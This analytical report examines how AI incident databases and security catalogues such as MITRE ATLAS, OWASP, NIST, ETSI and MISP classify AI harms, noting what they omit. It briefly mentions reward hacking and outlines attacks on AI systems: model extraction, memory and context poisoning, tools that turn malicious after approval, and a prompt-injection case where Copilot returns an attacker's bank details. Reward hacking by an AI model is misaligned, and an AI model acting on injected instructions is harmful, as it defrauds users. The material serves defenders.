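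Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of people affected, and every failure that contributed. Their list has 41 harms and 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", a term they define broadly to include the behaviour of creators, users and institutions.

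| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | A use that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

About 60% of the incidents involved a failure in how someone used the system, and 40% involved malicious use. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 cases. Most of the people harmed had never used the system. Harms to autonomy, the category that includes impersonation, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Hallucinations were the most common cause of harm to users.

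Testing a model's accuracy can protect a user who relies on its answers, but it does little for someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, because the model that made the video may have worked perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of the model mainly address harm to users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use the model.

The two kinds of failure often occur together, though. For briefs that lawyers filed with invented citations, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use, because the model made up the cases and the lawyers didn't check them. Either a better model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm, but coders can select only one of them as the cause under the MIT entity facet.

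When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case, which could affect the numbers. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. They also stress that the links they found between failures and harms are correlations, because news reports rarely contain enough information to establish a cause.

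Hoffmann's study for CSET covers all kinds of AI, and its results give technical faults more weight. She derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. Those incidents were not randomly selected, so she then tested the mechanisms on 200 chosen at random from the database.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
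| Misuse | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid |
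| Integration harm | Starbucks used scheduling software to save money, and staff got unpredictable shifts and incomes |

Hoffmann classes the first three as intentional and the rest as unintentional. AI failure was by far the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because the reports did not identify the model. That distinction affects who should act, since a developer can restrict misuse of its own product but has no control over a criminal who builds a harmful system.

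Integration harm is the mechanism that a fault-based catalogue is most likely to miss. Chicago police adopted a system that detects gunfire by sound, and its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. The problem came from the demand the alerts placed on a limited number of officers, not from a malfunction, so testing the software alone would not have found it.

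Hoffmann found that most incidents were unintentional, while Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the leading failure. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from their samples. Hoffmann's includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and other systems that fail at a particular task, whereas Li and colleagues studied generative AI, which is especially useful for deception. Even within generative AI, hallucination was a leading problem for text, while malicious use led for images, video and audio. Hoffmann also counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which raises her share of unintentional incidents.

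The studies suggest that developers' warnings match a large class of real harm, in which a system makes mistakes. The warnings include little about deliberate deception, careless checking or a bad fit with the workplace, which often harm people who will never read a model card.

### How news coverage shapes the counts

An incident enters the database only if someone notices it, a journalist reports it, and a contributor or editor adds it. Atherton, who edits the database, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people experiencing AI harms. Each step excludes some kinds of incidents more than others. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes of famous people to be overrepresented, because they are sensational and easy to understand. They expect secret use of AI at work to be underrepresented, because employees have a reason to hide it.

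Slow harms, such as rising electricity use and a gradual loss of creative work, are the hardest to record because there may be no event to report. According to an analysis of trends by subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, no year had more than three incidents under socioeconomic and environmental harm. This low count is weak evidence that the harm is rare, since the tracker's collection method would miss most of it.

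The same applies to faults that companies find before release. Only 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, but developers generally have no duty to publish what goes wrong in their own tests. A note from the AI Incident Database says that companies are in many ways best placed to catalogue incidents, but that documenting harm can expose them to lawsuits. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to report incidents to authorities, but only the most serious ones.

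Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search for earlier cases there, and at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency, but he sees value in preserving local reports that international media had ignored. Some of the incidents he added were old, including a wrongful arrest from June 2021, so the totals for past years can also change.

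Trends are difficult to interpret. The tracker shows fraud's share of incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025 and the share of robustness failures falling. Criminals may well be using AI more, but journalists may also have become more interested in deepfakes. And because shares must add up to 100%, the number of robustness failures could have risen while their share fell.

The skewed hiring model would probably never appear in an incident catalogue. Rejected applicants rarely learn their scores, and none of them can see the pattern across thousands of applications. Of the 148 incidents Atherton added, five concerned employment, pricing or other economic harm. One of these was an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools had secretly scored job applicants.

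## What catalogues of attacks on AI record and leave out

Incident databases miss the skewed hiring model because nobody notices the pattern. Catalogues of attacks leave it out by design, since they describe what adversaries do and nobody attacked the model. The best-known catalogue is ATLAS, from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS has an entry for harm to society, but it covers only harm caused by an attack.

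### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave on company networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of record. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. A technique is a way to achieve it, and may have more specific sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence, and a case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques.

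CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, opens with a case from 2020. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, targeted a model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, used the copy to find requests that the original would misjudge, and got the original to approve resources it should have refused. They never touched the code, so a catalogue of network intrusions would have covered little of the attack's central steps.

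The July 2026 data release of the catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, because an intruder looking for a model moves through a network much like any other intruder. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, including poisoning the target model. In the poisoned version of the hiring case, the recruiter learns that the company retrains on outside ratings (Reconnaissance), submits false ones (AI Attack Staging) and lowers a rival agency's scores (Impact).

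The catalogue has grown quickly:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | About 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The September figures are from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the November figures are from Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, a guide published by the security company Akto. The May figures combine CyberDefenders' counts with the number of mitigations given by EC-Council, a company that certifies security staff. EC-Council counts 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques, so accurate counts of the same release can differ by about 70. With sub-techniques included, the catalogue grew by half in eight months. Much of that growth came from a project to expand the catalogue, so the growth rate doesn't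 measure how fast attacks are increasing.

MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. A technique is "Feasible" if researchers have shown it can work, "Demonstrated" if a red team or similar exercise has used it on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it. Some techniques in ATLAS have only been shown in research, contrary to the common claim, made by Arpashree among others, that every technique traces back to something that actually happened. MITRE's fact sheet describes the sources as attack observations and "realistic demonstrations".

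The labels are not always reliable. In April 2026 MITRE added an entry for deepfake phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted person's voice or face to obtain money or passwords. The entry cites ten cases from the AI Incident Database, including the engineering firm Arup's reported loss of $25 million, yet MITRE labels it "Feasible". A defender who filtered the catalogue for techniques used in real attacks would miss it.

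### Additions for AI agents

Most of the recent additions concern agents, meaning systems in which a language model calls software tools and acts with little supervision. In October 2025 the security company Zenity contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques for them. Others followed in 2026, and Arpashree describes several:

- Context and memory poisoning, in which an attacker changes what an agent reads or remembers. A change to its memory can persist into later sessions.
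- Credential harvesting, in which an attacker uses an agent's own tools to collect passwords and access keys from connected systems.
- Agent clickbait, which is web content designed to lure a browsing agent into an unintended action.
- Poisoned tools, which behave honestly until people have approved them and then change.
- Use of a legitimate AI service as a hidden channel for sending commands to compromised machines.

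The sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, also dates from autumn 2025. It covers attackers who move from one system to another. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

In an older case study, based on a 2024 exercise by Zenity's researchers, a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, for a supplier's bank details. The attacker has manipulated what the assistant reads, so it returns the attacker's account number along with genuine-looking files, and the user could then send money to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to take over anyone's account. No real user lost money in the exercise.

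Describing attacks in the same terms also lets defenders compare them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several different attacks.

What gets added to a catalogue depends partly on who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 organisations helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The participants include five banks, several security companies and a hospital operator. All of them have systems to defend or sell services to organisations that do. None represents job applicants, patients or consumers, who would be more likely to propose an entry for harm that occurs without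 an attacker.

ATLAS also has no category for damage that agents do without an attacker's involvement. Its entry on tool invocation covers an adversary who gets an agent to run tools on the adversary's behalf. The entry applies if an agent deletes a company's files because an attacker hid an instruction in a document, but not if the agent deletes them because it misunderstood an employee.

### The External Harms entry

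ATLAS groups harm outside the attacked system under a single technique, External Harms, which dates from 2022. An adversary abuses access to a victim's system and uses its resources or capabilities to cause the harm. There are five sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What it covers | Evidence label |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | Realized |
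| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation | Demonstrated |
| Societal Harm | Harm that reaches the general public or vulnerable groups | Realized |
| User Harm | Harm to individual victims rather than to the organisation | Realized |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Theft of models, training data or similar assets | Realized |

These techniques are odd because they describe results, such as financial harm, whereas elsewhere in ATLAS a technique is something an attacker does. The sub-techniques also overlap, because some classify harm by type and others by victim. ATLAS defines User Harm to include financial and reputational harm to individuals, so the theft of a customer's savings fits under both User Harm and Financial Harm.

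The entry for Societal Harm defines it in one sentence, and its only example is the exposure of children to vulgar content. The entry has no references, while the deepfake entry has 15. It also doesn't distinguish between discrimination, political manipulation and pollution, which the MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy lists separately.

The ATLAS entry for External Harms gives defenders little help. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the digital artifacts they involve, such as files or network traffic, but its *External Harms* and *Societal Harm* pages list no artifacts. The *External Harms* page on PromptRiskDB, an independent site that indexes ATLAS, links the technique to no mitigations and places it under the Impact tactic. The placement is awkward because MITRE defines Impact as an attempt to manipulate, disrupt or destroy the victim's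 AI systems and data, or to erode confidence in them, which doesn't cover harm to people outside the system.

The External Harms entry makes more sense as the last step in a case study. It lets an analyst record the theft that an attacker makes possible by manipulating the office assistant, which a case study that stopped at the manipulation would leave out. A short definition may be enough for that purpose. But the entry is a poor basis for finding or comparing social harms, because an analyst gets to it only by tracing an attacker's actions.

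### What disappears without an attacker

The same harm can be inside or outside ATLAS depending on how it began:

| With an adversary | Without one |
|---|---|
| A recruiter submits false ratings, and qualified applicants get low scores | The model learns to give similar scores from the company's past hiring |
| An attacker makes a chatbot add false citations so that its answer looks trustworthy | A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented by itself |
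| Users coordinate to teach a chatbot abusive language | A chatbot picks up the same language from ordinary web pages |

Only the items in the left column fit an ATLAS entry. The last of them is a real case study of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with the public in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day after users fed it coordinated abuse. The catalogue includes Tay because of what those users did, rather than because of what its posts meant to the people insulted in them.

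ATLAS includes unintended faults as opportunities for attackers. Two techniques concern hallucinations. In one, an adversary looks for things a model tends to invent, such as the name of a nonexistent software package. In the other, the adversary creates something under that name and waits for people to trust it. ATLAS treats overreliance similarly, with several entries describing content designed to abuse a user's trust in a system. It has no entry for overreliance that involves no attacker, such as when a recruiter trusts a wrong score that nobody manipulated.

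This can distort a company's response as well as its records. Suppose the hiring company discovers the false ratings, and its security team removes them, restores last month's model and closes the incident. The team has repaired the damage from the attack, but the restored model still has the skew it learned from the company's own records, so applicants from the disfavoured group are still losing jobs.

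ATLAS mainly covers one of the six mechanisms of harm that Hoffmann identified, attacks on AI systems. Some entries, such as deepfake phishing, fall under a second, misuse. ATLAS leaves out the three unintentional mechanisms because it records deliberate attacks. Hoffmann warned that measures aimed only at the model could also neglect two of these in particular, failures of human oversight and integration harms.

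### Where other security catalogues draw the line

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, document AI 100-2, is as strict as ATLAS. Its 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers harmful content under a goal called misuse enablement, which involves getting around the restrictions on a generative model. It doesn't cover a model that gives harmful answers when nobody is trying to make it do so. This omission matters less for NIST than it would for a stand-alone catalogue, because the agency's AI Risk Management Framework deals separately with bias and with people's misreading of a system's output.

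OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers more than attacks in the 2025 edition of its top ten for language model applications. The list includes misinformation, and this entry now covers overreliance, which had its own entry in 2023. In one scenario, a medical chatbot harms patients by giving inaccurate answers, and OWASP states that no attacker is needed. The list also includes excessive agency, where an application has more permissions than it needs and can take damaging actions when the model goes wrong, whatever the cause.

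OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, from December 2025, also covers accidents. Its entry on cascading failures includes errors, such as hallucinations, that spread from one agent to others. Most of the other entries involve an adversary. Neither OWASP list has an entry for discrimination.

OWASP can include these harms more easily because it lists weaknesses for developers to fix. A weakness can exist without anyone exploiting it, while an attack technique always involves someone using it. Both kinds of catalogue can still describe the same problem. CyberDefenders recommends ATLAS for techniques and cases, and NIST and OWASP for vocabulary and framing the risk.

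*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), published by the European standards body ETSI as TS 104 050, defines a threat as consisting of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset, so every threat involves an attacker. The document is an ontology, so it records how things are related as well as what category they belong to. A taxonomy can state that forgery is a kind of manipulation, and an ontology can add that a threat agent enacts a threat, that the threat exploits a weakness, and that the result may be an unwanted incident. AI can be the attacker's tool or the target.

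ETSI's relations make the causes of an attack easier to follow than a list would, but they leave out the people affected. ETSI's definition of a threat refers to harm to "a system or organization". In the poisoned hiring case, the company is the victim and the rejected applicants are not mentioned. ETSI does advise assessors to consider how a change in a model's output ultimately affects users and the physical world, so an assessor could add the applicants.

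ETSI mentions bias in a note on data poisoning, pointing out that poisoned data may make a system biased even if the original data was unbiased. It doesn't discuss bias that comes from the original data. It also leaves ethics undefined, remarking only that different schools of ethics would affect an AI system differently.

ETSI departs from its own definition of a threat when it names users' overconfidence in a model's predictions as a potential threat. Its example is a user who assumes that an antivirus program will catch new families of malware, when the program recognises only those in its training data. The user's mistake is not an adverse action by a threat agent. The malware's author could count as the threat agent in this example, but there is no equivalent when a recruiter is overconfident in a hiring score.

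| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Does it need an attacker? | Nearest entry to social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A means of attack | Yes | Societal Harm |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack on machine learning | Yes | Misuse enablement |
| OWASP, language models | A weakness in an application | No | Misinformation |
| OWASP, agents | A risk in an application that uses agents | Not always | Cascading failures, misuse of people's trust |
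| ETSI TS 104 050 | An asset, an agent and an action | Yes, with one apparent exception | Overconfidence |

### A sorting step before the catalogues

The security company Sophos proposes a simpler taxonomy in *A double-edged bleeding edge* (2026), whose two main categories are malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. Sophos calls it a triage layer, which analysts would use to label a new incident quickly before turning to ATLAS, the MIT repository, NIST's taxonomy or Microsoft's list of agent failures for detail.

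Categories of malicious use differ in how much the AI does. In an AI-generated attack, the model produces something, such as a fraudulent website, and a person carries out the rest of the attack. In an AI-augmented attack, the model works during the attack itself. Sophos's example is LameHug, malware that used an online language model to generate new commands on each infected machine. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out most of the steps. The fullest documented case is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty targets, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

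The targeting category covers attacks on models, poisoned language models, fake AI software, and coding agents that install a compromised component during a task. Sophos separates attackers' use of AI from the targeting of AI because the two call for different defences. Existing tools may catch AI-written phishing emails, and the main difficulty is their volume. A compromised component is a problem of trust in suppliers. Sophos argues that a claim such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if the figure combines the two categories.

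ATLAS mostly covers attacks that target AI, with little on attacks that use it. Sophos cites Anthropic's June 2026 finding that ATT&CK also lacked identifiers for what the most capable attackers do with agents. MITRE has since started to fill that gap. ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques that focus on AI or are enabled by it, and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

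Sophos's argument about the 300% figure applies just as well to harm without an attacker. A total that combined phishing emails with discriminatory hiring scores would be even harder to interpret. But the taxonomy has no category for harm without an attacker. Analysts are meant to record "who's using what against whom", which has no good answer for the skewed hiring model. Sophos does refer analysts to the MIT repository, which has a subdomain for unfair discrimination, but they reach that step only if an incident looks malicious.

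### Why a narrow scope is useful

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it needed a record of attackers' behaviour for a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside a network. The researchers wanted to know what data from individual computers would reveal these intruders, so an entry was useful if it described behaviour that left a trace.

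Security teams still use these catalogues in that way. CyberDefenders advises them to take each technique in a case study and ask whether they would detect it and what would catch the next step. An analyst investigating stolen passwords needs entries that suggest where to look. An entry called "worsening inequality" would give the analyst nothing to search for and no account to block. Many such entries would make the useful ones harder to find.

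A security analyst can revoke a password or isolate a server, but usually can't change a company's hiring policy or judge whether a difference between groups is unlawful. If the skewed model were reported to the analyst, the report would probably wait until someone forwarded it to the legal or personnel department.

The argument about traces is weaker for AI than for networks. Sophos notes that attacks on models often look like normal activity, and may show up only when someone measures patterns across many queries over time. Discrimination can similarly be detected by comparing thousands of scores, though not from any single rejection. A company that already stores a model's inputs and outputs to catch attackers may have most of the data it needs to check for discrimination, if it also knows which group each applicant belongs to.

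Societal Harm is one of the least useful entries in ATLAS for detecting or stopping an attack. MITRE could reasonably remove it or link it to a catalogue that describes social harms properly. ATLAS's narrow scope is sound as long as readers know about it, but it becomes a problem when an organisation treats ATLAS as a list of everything that can go wrong with AI. CyberDefenders encourages risk and audit teams to cite ATLAS technique numbers in policies instead of referring vaguely to "AI risk". This makes a policy more precise about attacks, but a policy that cited nothing else would not require anyone to check a hiring model for discrimination.

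### How organisations share AI security incidents

In the United States, sharing is largely voluntary. In January 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency published a playbook that describes how companies and government bodies can exchange information on AI cybersecurity (CISA, 2025). CISA wants AI providers, developers and adopters to use it to share incident information that others can act on. The hiring company could use the process to warn others about the false ratings. The process wouldn't cover skew from the company's own records, because that isn't a cybersecurity incident.

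The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence". Banking, energy and other sectors already have such centres. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was still in development in February 2026, when a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

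Some in the industry doubt that a new body is needed. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own centre, argues for using the centres that already exist. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the hiring case gives its argument some support. Poisoned ratings would matter most to other employers and recruitment firms, which a general AI centre might not reach.

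GOLD EAGLE, which the White House announced in July 2026, is a clearinghouse in which government and companies use advanced AI to find, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). It responds to officials' concern that attackers could use the same AI systems to exploit those vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). It is easy to mistake for an AI incident centre, but the flaws it handles can be in any software, not only in AI systems.

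The information MITRE shares, like that in the government schemes, is about adversaries. MITRE now publishes ATLAS releases monthly and has started a series of rapid reports to analyse major AI security incidents sooner. Defenders can also get ATLAS through MISP.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would go further. It aims to improve the tracking of both security and safety incidents involving AI. Safety incidents need not have an attacker, so such a law could cover accidents that existing security channels leave out. Whether it covered discrimination would depend on how broadly regulators read "safety", which often means physical danger. For now, an employer that finds bias in its own hiring model can report it to the AI Incident Database, but the risk of lawsuits makes that unlikely.

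## How threat intelligence platforms carry AI risk categories

Security teams exchange reports of attacks through MISP, an open-source sharing platform whose public libraries now include labels for machine learning failures, types of bias and the EU's AI Act. An analyst at the hiring company could use these labels to report either version of the skewed model. A report on the recruiter's false ratings would give other employers an address to block and a method to look for. A report on the skew the model learned from the company's own records could carry a label for bias, but most of the fields that recipients act on would be empty.

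### How an analyst labels an event

Suppose the analyst wants to warn other employers about the false ratings.

1. The analyst creates an *event*, MISP's record of one case, and chooses which organisations may receive it.
2. The analyst adds *attributes*, which are single pieces of data such as the internet address the ratings came from, and can flag any that are suitable for automatic detection.
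3. The analyst attaches *machine tags* from one or more taxonomies, either to the whole event or to a single attribute.
4. The analyst links *galaxy clusters*, which are entries in a shared knowledge base. The ATLAS entry on poisoning training data is one.
5. The analyst publishes the event. Recipients' servers copy it, and their own rules act on the labels.

Dulaunoy and Iklody (2025), in *MISP taxonomy format*, specify how to write a machine tag. It has a namespace, which identifies the vocabulary, a predicate, which is a category in that vocabulary, and sometimes a value. The analyst might attach these two:

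- `tlp:amber`
- `admiralty-scale:information-credibility="2"`

The first tag uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing rules in which amber means that recipients may share the report with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. The second tag rates the information as "probably true" on a scale that NATO also uses. Every tag starts with its namespace, so software can distinguish between identical words from different vocabularies. The idea comes from photography, where people began using machine tags in 2007 to attach precise locations to their pictures.

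Each taxonomy is a small text file that lists the permitted labels and gives each a readable description and a permanent identifier. A label can also have a number from 0 to 100, for scoring and filtering. "Probably true" has the number 75, so an employer could have its server ignore anything with a lower number. But "possibly true" and "truth cannot be judged" are both 50, so a rule that uses only the number can't distinguish a moderately credible report from one that nobody could assess. The MIT repository's "Other" code is ambiguous in a similar way.

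Tags are short and have no links to one another. A galaxy cluster can include a description, references and relations to other clusters, such as a link from a criminal group to the malware it uses. MISP lets organisations replace or extend the default clusters and keep their versions private. MISP also stores each link to a cluster as a machine tag, so recipients can filter on clusters as they do on tags.

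A recipient might set rules that forward every event about poisoning to its machine learning team and load the flagged addresses into its firewall. These rules depend on exact wording. In 2022 a new version of the Traffic Light Protocol replaced the label "white" with "clear". A server that released only reports marked "white" would have held back new reports marked "clear", which anyone was free to read. The MISP project kept both labels, assumed that they meant the same thing, and urged users to review their workflows.

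### The same report in STIX

The other common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard from the industry body OASIS. MISP can export events to it. STIX describes each attacker, technique or trace as a separate object, rather than putting everything in a single record, and connects them with relationship objects. For example, an "indicates" relationship can link an indicator to an attack pattern, and a "uses" relationship can link a threat actor to the same pattern.

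| Information | In MISP | In STIX |
|---|---|---|
| The report as a whole | Event | Report or grouping |
| The address the ratings came from | Attribute | Indicator or observed data |
| Data poisoning as a method | Galaxy cluster | Attack pattern |
| A known attacker | Galaxy cluster | Threat actor or intrusion set |
| A defence | Galaxy cluster | Course of action |
| Limits on sharing | Traffic Light Protocol tag | Marking definition |
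| Any other classification | Machine tag | Text in an object's list of labels |

The last row matters most for AI risk categories. STIX labels are free text, so the conversion keeps a machine tag's text but drops its taxonomy's definitions. Recipients who don't have the taxonomy have to guess what the label means. Techniques and attackers convert better because STIX has object types for them.

STIX has no standard object for discrimination or for the people an event harms. Version 2.1 includes an incident object, but it has hardly any fields beyond a name and a description. Organisations can define extensions, although these help only if recipients' software supports them.

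### Vocabularies for tagging AI

MISP's public directory has more than 150 taxonomies, and at least six are relevant to AI.

| Vocabulary | Source of the terms | What a tag describes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes in machine learning | Microsoft and Harvard researchers, 2019 | How a system failed |
| AI safety benchmark | MLCommons' version 0.5, 2024 | A type of hazardous reply from a chatbot |
| AI bias terminology | A NIST draft, 2021 | A type of bias |
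| EU AI Act | Regulation 2024/1689 | A category from the law |
| Information origin | A contributor to MISP, 2023 | Whether a person or an AI system made the content |
| Organisational cyber harm | A published taxonomy of the effects of cyberattacks | The damage an attack did |

The failure-mode vocabulary comes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard University. The paper puts intentional and unintentional failures into a single scheme, to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers common terms. MISP's summary describes an intentional failure as one in which an adversary tries to make a system misclassify something, reveal private training data or give up its algorithm, and an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".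 Intentional failures include data poisoning and model theft. Unintentional failures include incomplete testing and reward hacking, in which a system finds an undesirable way to score well on its objective.

Unlike ATLAS, this vocabulary therefore gives security analysts a label for failures without an attacker. But it divides failures into intentional and unintentional, and both categories mainly describe technical faults. The skewed hiring model fits the general definition of an unintentional failure quite well, because it correctly reproduces the company's past decisions and the outcome is bad. But none of the specific failures listed describes discrimination. The analyst could choose "incomplete testing", because nobody compared the scores between groups before launch, but recipients who saw only that label would not know what had gone wrong.

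A March 2026 release included the vocabularies for the AI safety benchmark, bias and the AI Act. MISP (2026) presented the benchmark and bias vocabularies as a response to "emerging AI risks". Both were already in the January edition of the format specification, IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2026), which also gives their sources.

The benchmark vocabulary follows MLCommons' first public version. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) tested seven of its 13 hazard categories, using 43,090 prompts. The tested categories are mostly types of crime, along with hate, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction (SiliconANGLE, 2024). MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model* defines the violent crimes category as covering replies that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. An analyst could use that tag for a chatbot that helped someone plan an assault, but not for a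 hiring model, which only produces scores.

The bias vocabulary is a glossary of standalone definitions from NIST's 2021 draft on bias in AI. It is more promising for the hiring case, since the draft includes historical bias, which data inherit from past decisions. The AI Act vocabulary could also help. The Act classes software that selects job applicants as high-risk, so recipients could use a label for that class to work out which legal duties to check. The label would describe only the kind of system, though, so it would also apply to a hiring model that treated everyone fairly.

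Two of these vocabularies follow documents that their publishers have since replaced. NIST published its final guidance on bias in 2022, and MLCommons reduced its 13 hazard categories to 12 in version 1.0 of its benchmark, *AILuminate*. MISP's April 2025 list doesn't include the benchmark vocabulary, so MISP probably adopted version 0.5 after version 1.0 was out. Analysts can still use the old categories to communicate clearly with other MISP users, but comparing MISP events with newer test results is harder because categories with similar names may be defined differently.

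The vocabulary for organisational cyber harm comes closest to describing damage instead of faults. The IETF lists its categories as physical, economic, psychological, reputational, and social or societal. An analyst could use it to record that people lost jobs because of the false ratings, which no tag for data poisoning describes. However, it classifies the effects of cyberattacks, and its name limits it to harm to organisations, so applying it to the model that nobody attacked would go beyond its scope.

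### Galaxies for AI

The AI galaxies vary even more, as MISP's list from June 2026 shows.

| Galaxy | Entries | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS attack patterns | 91 | A means of attack |
| ATLAS courses of action | 26 | A defence |
| Agent Threat Rules | 336 | A rule for detecting an attack on an AI agent |
| PLOT4ai | 138 | A card describing something that could go wrong with an AI system |

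MISP's ATLAS galaxies appear to be out of date. They contain 26 defences, the same number as ATLAS's September 2025 release, and 91 attack patterns, fewer than that release had. An analyst who searched them for a recent technique, such as deepfake phishing, would probably not find it and might conclude that ATLAS had no entry for it.

Agent Threat Rules covers some of the same topics in a more practical form. Its rules address prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in what an agent reads), poisoned tools, attacks on the servers that connect agents to outside software, and compromised "skills" (packages of instructions an agent can load). Each rule has a category and a severity, and MISP includes links to known vulnerabilities, OWASP's lists or ATLAS where someone has mapped them. Among the AI galaxies, it matches a security team's work most directly, because a team can compare a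 rule with its own agents' activity. But it offers little to someone investigating harm that involved no attack.

PLOT4ai, short for Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, is broader. Its author, Barberá (2025), in *PLOT4AI 2.0*, describes how it grew from 86 threats in 2022 to 138, with additions for generative AI, agents and complex deployments. OECD's *PLOT4AI*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, gives eight categories:

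- data and data governance
- privacy and data protection
- bias, fairness and discrimination
- safety and environmental impact
- cybersecurity
- ethics and fundamental rights
- transparency and accessibility
- accountability and oversight

Cybersecurity is one of PLOT4ai's eight categories, so most of PLOT4ai covers what ATLAS leaves out. Barberá uses the word "threat" for any source of risk, with or without an adversary. Someone who filtered MISP for "AI threats" and combined PLOT4ai with Agent Threat Rules would get a mix of warnings about attackers and advice on fairness.

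The cards also have a different purpose from most threat intelligence. Design teams use them in workshops to consider what could go wrong with a system, and each card includes an explanation and possible mitigations. Linking a card to an event gives recipients useful background and perhaps a remedy, but no information about what happened, who is responsible or whether the same thing is happening to them.

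### Why disinformation fitted

MISP already covered one social harm, disinformation, before the current interest in AI. In 2019, volunteers from security and disinformation research, working through the Credibility Coalition, published AMITT, a catalogue of influence techniques modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK. AMITT later became DISARM, which the DISARM Foundation maintains. MISP's AMITT galaxy has 61 entries. Its four DISARM galaxies now list 298 techniques, 139 countermeasures, 94 detection methods and 33 types of actor.

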